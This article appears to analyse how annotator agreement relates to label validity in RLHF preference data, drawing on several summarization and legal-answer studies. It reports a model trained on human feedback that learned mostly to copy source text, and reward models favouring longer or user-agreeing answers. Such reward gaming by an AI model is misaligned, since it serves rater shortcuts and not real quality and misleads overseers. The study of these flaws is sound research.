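One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The guidelines penalised invented information but not copying. The untrained model copied occasionally, its copied summaries were accurate, and training reinforced the copying. In support of this explanation, the researchers found in their own check that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries by the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 by the model trained on human-written summaries. Annotators who preferred the copying model to the other may simply have been following the guidelines.

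However, accuracy does not easily explain why annotators preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also suspected that annotators saved time by mainly checking whether sentences appeared in the post, which is quicker than reading carefully to judge whether a summary covers it. The researchers say they failed to detect and penalise this behaviour. Length may also have contributed, because the copying model's summaries were 55 to 75 tokens long, longer than many that Reddit users write.

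In the later OpenAI campaign, Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators closely, and the annotators then rated extracts copied from Reddit posts poorly. On news articles, the same annotators still preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary, and the researchers generally agreed with those choices when they checked them by hand. An annotator who always favoured copied text would therefore have labelled both datasets equally consistently, while being mostly right about news and mostly wrong about Reddit.

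On Reddit summaries, Ziegler's annotators agreed with each other 46 percent of the time and with the researchers 38 percent of the time, which is consistent with a shared shortcut but does not prove one. Both rates come from outputs of the untrained model, which copied far less than the trained one. Nobody reported agreement on the trained model's outputs, but it was probably high. The majority of annotators preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one on 96 percent of posts. If each annotator had the same probability of preferring it on every post, that probability was about 88 percent, and two annotators would have agreed on about 79 percent of pairs. That is higher than the 72 percent in Stiennon's campaign, even though the researchers considered these judgments a mismatch with the quality they wanted.

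### How a shared shortcut raises agreement

Reliability and validity can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose careful annotators pick the better of two summaries on 75 percent of pairs and make independent mistakes. Other annotators always look for the summary that copies more, and they identify it on 95 percent of pairs. That summary is the better one on 60 percent of pairs.

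| | Careful annotators | Annotators who look for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Two of them agree | 62.5% | 90.5% |
| One of them picks the better summary | 75% | 59% |
| A majority of five picks the better summary | 90% | 60% |

Extra votes help the careful group because its members rarely make the same mistakes, but they barely help the other group, whose mistakes are mostly the same.

Selecting annotators by agreement can make this worse. Suppose seven in ten annotators take the shortcut of looking for copying, and the rest work carefully and make mistakes unrelated to copying. An annotator who takes the shortcut matches a random colleague about 80 percent of the time, while a careful annotator does so about 57 percent of the time. Dismissing the annotators who agree least with their colleagues would therefore remove the careful ones.

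Scale AI's quality control in Ziegler's campaign was open to this problem. If the trusted annotators who set the test items shared a habit, labelers with the same habit would have scored better. Ziegler and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with their earlier ratings from 1 to 10, where people could pass the checks with simple strategies when most honest scores were 7 or 8.

Agreement does limit how valid labels can be. For each pair, let *e* be the probability that an annotator picks the better output minus the probability that they pick the worse one, so that *e* runs from −1 to 1. If annotators answer independently and alike, their agreement is *A* = (1 + 𝔼[*e*²])/2, and the share of pairs on which they pick the better output is *V* = (1 + 𝔼[*e*])/2. By the same reasoning that bounds the accuracy ceiling,

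$$\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Higher agreement makes very good labels possible, but it does not rule out bad ones. At 73 percent agreement, annotators could be picking the better output on anywhere from 16 to 84 percent of pairs. At 90 percent agreement, the range is 5 to 95 percent. Real campaigns are unlikely to be near the bottom of these ranges, because annotators are rarely wrong about most pairs. But they can be wrong about most pairs of one kind, as Bai's annotators may have been when one answer had impressive web addresses that did not work.

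### Legal answers with a known order

Researchers can measure validity directly if they know which output is better before anyone judges the outputs. *JudgmentBench* attempts this with 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. They set the level by specifying how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance each answer should have. They generated 50 versions of every answer at every level.

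The 51 participating lawyers alternated between two methods. On one task, a lawyer scored an answer from each level against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. On the next, the lawyer compared the three answers in pairs and chose the better answer in each pair.

| | Rubric scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
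| Tasks on which pooled judgments put excellent above intermediate | 57% | 97% |
| Average rank correlation between the pooled and intended orders | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Direct comparisons recovered the intended order far better and took less than half the time, but two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task chose the same level only 55.3 percent of the time. If each lawyer independently favoured the higher level 66.9 percent of the time, they would agree on 55.7 percent of pairs, which is almost the observed rate. By the formula above, labels with 55.3 percent agreement can be at most about 66 percent accurate, so these labels were roughly as valid as their agreement allowed.

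Judgments with such low agreement produced a nearly correct order because the researchers pooled them, with an average of 17 comparisons for each task and pair of levels. If each comparison is right 67 percent of the time and mistakes are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93 percent of the time. Reward models also learn from many comparisons, so independent mistakes partly cancel out in training.

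The results for rubric scores were different. When two lawyers scored the same answer, their reliability was 0.442, which the researchers describe as moderate, but the pooled scores barely followed the intended order. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Many of the criteria therefore did not separate the levels, and collecting more scores would not solve that problem.

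The agreement figures can't be compared with one another, so they don't show that rubrics produced more agreement than comparisons. The 0.442 comes from 206 cases in which lawyers scored the same answer, while the comparison figures mostly concern different versions of each answer. Lawyers also matched the majority of their colleagues on 66.2 percent of comparisons, which is a third kind of measure.

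The bigger difficulty is that the answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of comparisons. To measure the effect of length, the researchers rewrote the lower-level answers to be longer than the excellent ones and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. Preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 13 of the 20 points by which the original preference exceeded the 50 percent expected from guessing, and everything else accounts for about 7 points, with a 95 percent range of 0.7 to 13.2.

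A longer legal answer may be better because it covers more exceptions, so the lawyers' preference for length was not necessarily a bias. The rewritten answers may also have improved in ways other than length. But the result makes the high rank correlation harder to interpret, because pooling 17 judgments strengthens a shared preference for length as well as a shared perception of quality. Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice favoured the higher level in 55.7 percent of comparisons, compared with 74.3 percent for those with four to seven years. If the most experienced lawyers are the best judges, the intended order may not match quality closely.

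### People who disagree with themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check whether a label records a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent. The paper suggests testing for this by giving annotators the same item again, either unchanged or reworded, and checking whether their answers stay the same.

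They looked for such repeats in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored responses or prompts on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the same person's scores for two nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, scores for similar prompts differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases. One PRISM annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

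In 44 of the PRISM cases, the text was exactly the same. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning the content gave no basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences people had constructed on the spot. Only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. These counts cover only answers that changed by 15 points or more, and they depend on the researchers' reading of what each annotator was thinking.

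In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues present this difference as the shift that filtering produces, but if the two halves rated the same prompts equally often, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

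These results show that selecting consistent annotators changes the labels, but not that the remaining labels are better. The scale stops at 100, so the ratings of someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 cannot vary much. Consistent annotators would therefore tend to be strict ones even if they were no more thoughtful, and filtering for consistency could narrow the range of views on harm. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

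They also point out that consistency checks cannot show whether an annotator understands a word as the developer intended. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will label consistently, even if the developer wanted answers that people can act on. Clearer guidelines could correct this, but researchers would first need to ask annotators what they think the word means.

This evidence concerns ratings. Comparisons may be more stable because annotators do not have to remember how they used a scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete outputs is a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

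### Training on the labels that agree

Stiennon and colleagues tried two ways of keeping only the labels with the most agreement, and neither improved the reward model, as it should have if agreement were a good guide to quality. Leaving out labels that annotators had given with low confidence lowered the model's accuracy, even though those labels were less useful than high-confidence ones. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers brought no improvement.

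This is partly because the information in a label grows with the square of the popular answer's lead. A label that matches the popular answer 80 percent of the time has a lead of 0.6 and an information value of 0.36, while one that matches it 60 percent of the time has a lead of 0.2 and a value of 0.04. It takes about nine of the weaker labels to provide as much information as one of the stronger, but the weaker labels still provide some, so Bai's campaign may have lost useful data by discarding the weakest preferences. Stiennon's researchers measured accuracy on labels from the same annotators, so their test would not have detected a mistake that most of the annotators shared.

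Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used Stiennon's data to vary agreement more systematically. They built four training sets, each with 2,000 comparisons that several people had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of levels, and one was a random sample. Annotators split 11 to 11 on one comparison in the data and 22 to 0 on another.

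The reward model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement data was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor then used Kendall's τ to measure how well each model's scores matched expert ratings of news summaries.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
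| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that pairs with high agreement mostly have an obvious winner and teach a model little about finer differences. The table only partly supports this. Averaged over the four qualities, the spread and the highest-agreement set both score 0.57, and the random sample scores 0.63. The held-out comparisons were a random sample too, so the spread had the advantage of resembling the test. They trained only one reward model for each of the four sets, whereas Stiennon's team trained three to ten for each setting because the random starting point affected the results. Small differences between the three better sets could therefore be chance.

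The poor result for the lowest-agreement set is easier to believe, because a label on an evenly split pair is close to random. But the experiment selected pairs instead of changing how people judged them. High agreement in these sets mostly reflects a wide gap in quality between the two outputs, so the results do not predict what would happen if better guidelines raised agreement on the same pairs.

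Researchers can also keep every comparison and change how strongly each one counts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dataset. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference across the models, calling the result the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the annotator's label.

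Some of those labels look like mistakes. In one case a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The preference strength was −5.86.

The researchers sorted the pairs by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the weakest two tenths did worse than guessing on held-out comparisons, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The models trained on the remaining tenths all learned something useful, but the one trained on the strongest tenth was not the best and appeared to memorise its data.

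To use all the data, Wang, Zheng and colleagues replaced each label with a probability. If *s* is the preference strength, the soft label is α = σ(*s*), and the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\big[\alpha \log p + (1-\alpha)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. A strength of 2 gives a soft label of 0.88, and a strength of 0 gives 0.5, so the reward model learns to score the two responses equally. At −5.86 the soft label is about 0.003, which nearly reverses the annotator's choice. The researchers report that this kind of adjustment made training more stable and improved the final language model.

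The method corrects individual slips well but cannot correct a mistake that most annotators share. The ten reward models learned from the annotators' choices, so they reproduce what the majority chose. If most annotators liked answers with dead links, those pairs would get a high preference strength and a soft label near 1. When the researchers compared the original labels with GPT-4's choices, the two matched on 95.6 percent of the pairs with the highest strength and 16.4 percent of those with the lowest. This is some independent support, although GPT-4's choices may reflect some of the same preferences as the annotators', such as favoring longer answers.

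*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* addresses shared mistakes more directly. It attributes reward models' tendency to favor longer answers, and answers that agree with the user, largely to annotators who lack the knowledge or time to judge an answer. Its method adjusts the probability formula used to train reward models according to how well an annotator's choice should match their true preference. The resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy. The method requires an estimate of what annotators can judge, which an agreement rate does not provide.

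### What low agreement costs

Low agreement is still undesirable because disagreement makes each label less informative. At 63 percent agreement, a campaign would need about 1.8 times as many labels as at 73 percent to get the same information. Averaging many votes worked for the legal answers, but only because the researchers collected 17 judgments for each comparison of levels. Most preference campaigns collect one judgment per comparison.

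Low agreement also makes careless work harder to detect. The table shows how many shared pairs a campaign would need to catch four in five annotators who guess on half the pairs and judge the rest carefully, while wrongly flagging one careful annotator in twenty.

| Careful annotator's agreement with the reference answers | Half-guesser's agreement | Shared pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | about 20 |
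| 73% | 61.5% | about 100 |
| 60% | 55% | about 600 |

With 10 to 20 percent of the work shared, as in Stiennon's campaign, and 73 percent agreement, a labeler who guessed half the time would have to complete 500 to 1,000 comparisons before the researchers could reliably detect the guessing. At 60 percent agreement, it would take 3,000 to 6,000.

Ziegler and colleagues made this argument after collecting their own labels, and added that averaging more labels does not solve every practical difficulty. They suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people may disagree about which flaw is worst but still accept that the other has found a real one. Tasks like these could raise agreement without giving annotators a new shortcut, because they would have to find a flaw in the text.

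Agreement with the researchers is also different from agreement among annotators. Stiennon's team agreed with its annotators much more often than Ziegler's team did, and avoided training a model that mostly copied from the source text. This favours measuring agreement with people who have judged carefully, although the two campaigns differed in many other ways. Agreement with the researchers still doesn't prove that labels are valid, because training annotators to match the researchers also passes on the researchers' mistakes.

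### Checks that do not depend on agreement

The most direct check of label quality is to plant errors. A researcher can copy an answer, insert a false date or a dead link into the copy, and ask annotators to compare the two versions. The researcher already knows which is better. This result, together with the agreement rate on ordinary pairs, can help identify what kind of problem an annotation campaign has.

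| | Annotators catch most planted errors | Annotators miss many planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | They share a standard that covers these errors | They probably share a shortcut |
| Low agreement | The pairs are close, or people have different priorities | People are careless or lack the knowledge |

Planted errors have to look like the other items that annotators judge. The test items in Ziegler's campaign came from the untrained model, so annotators could in principle tell them apart once the trained model's outputs had changed. Planted errors of one type test only whether annotators catch that type, so annotators who have learned to click on links may still miss a wrong date.

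Outputs of known quality can test broader judgments only if quality does not rise with an obvious feature such as length. *JudgmentBench* would have been easier to interpret if half of the excellent answers had been shorter than the others from the start. The researchers swapped the lengths afterwards, and a similar swap is a useful test for any suspected cue. If annotators reverse their choices when only the formatting or the length changes, their agreement partly reflects that cue.

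Independent experts can find problems that researchers did not think to plant. These experts should not be people who wrote the guidelines or trained the annotators, because they would share the same assumptions. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose labels trained it. A good result then shows only that the model has learned to please them. Gooding and Mansoor's comparison with expert ratings avoids this problem, although the experts rated news summaries and the training data came from Reddit.

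The trained model is often the most revealing evidence about the labels, because training exaggerates small biases in them. If annotators slightly favour copied sentences, the model can end up doing little but copying. Ziegler's team found this problem by counting the sentences its model had copied from the source. Stiennon's team checked for length and found that it explained about a third of the advantage that its largest model gained from human feedback. After the team controlled for length, people still preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time.

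Such a check can only be done once annotators have finished some of the work. A team that collects labels in batches, as Stiennon's did, can look for copying, excess length or invented sources after the first batch and change the guidelines before paying for the next.
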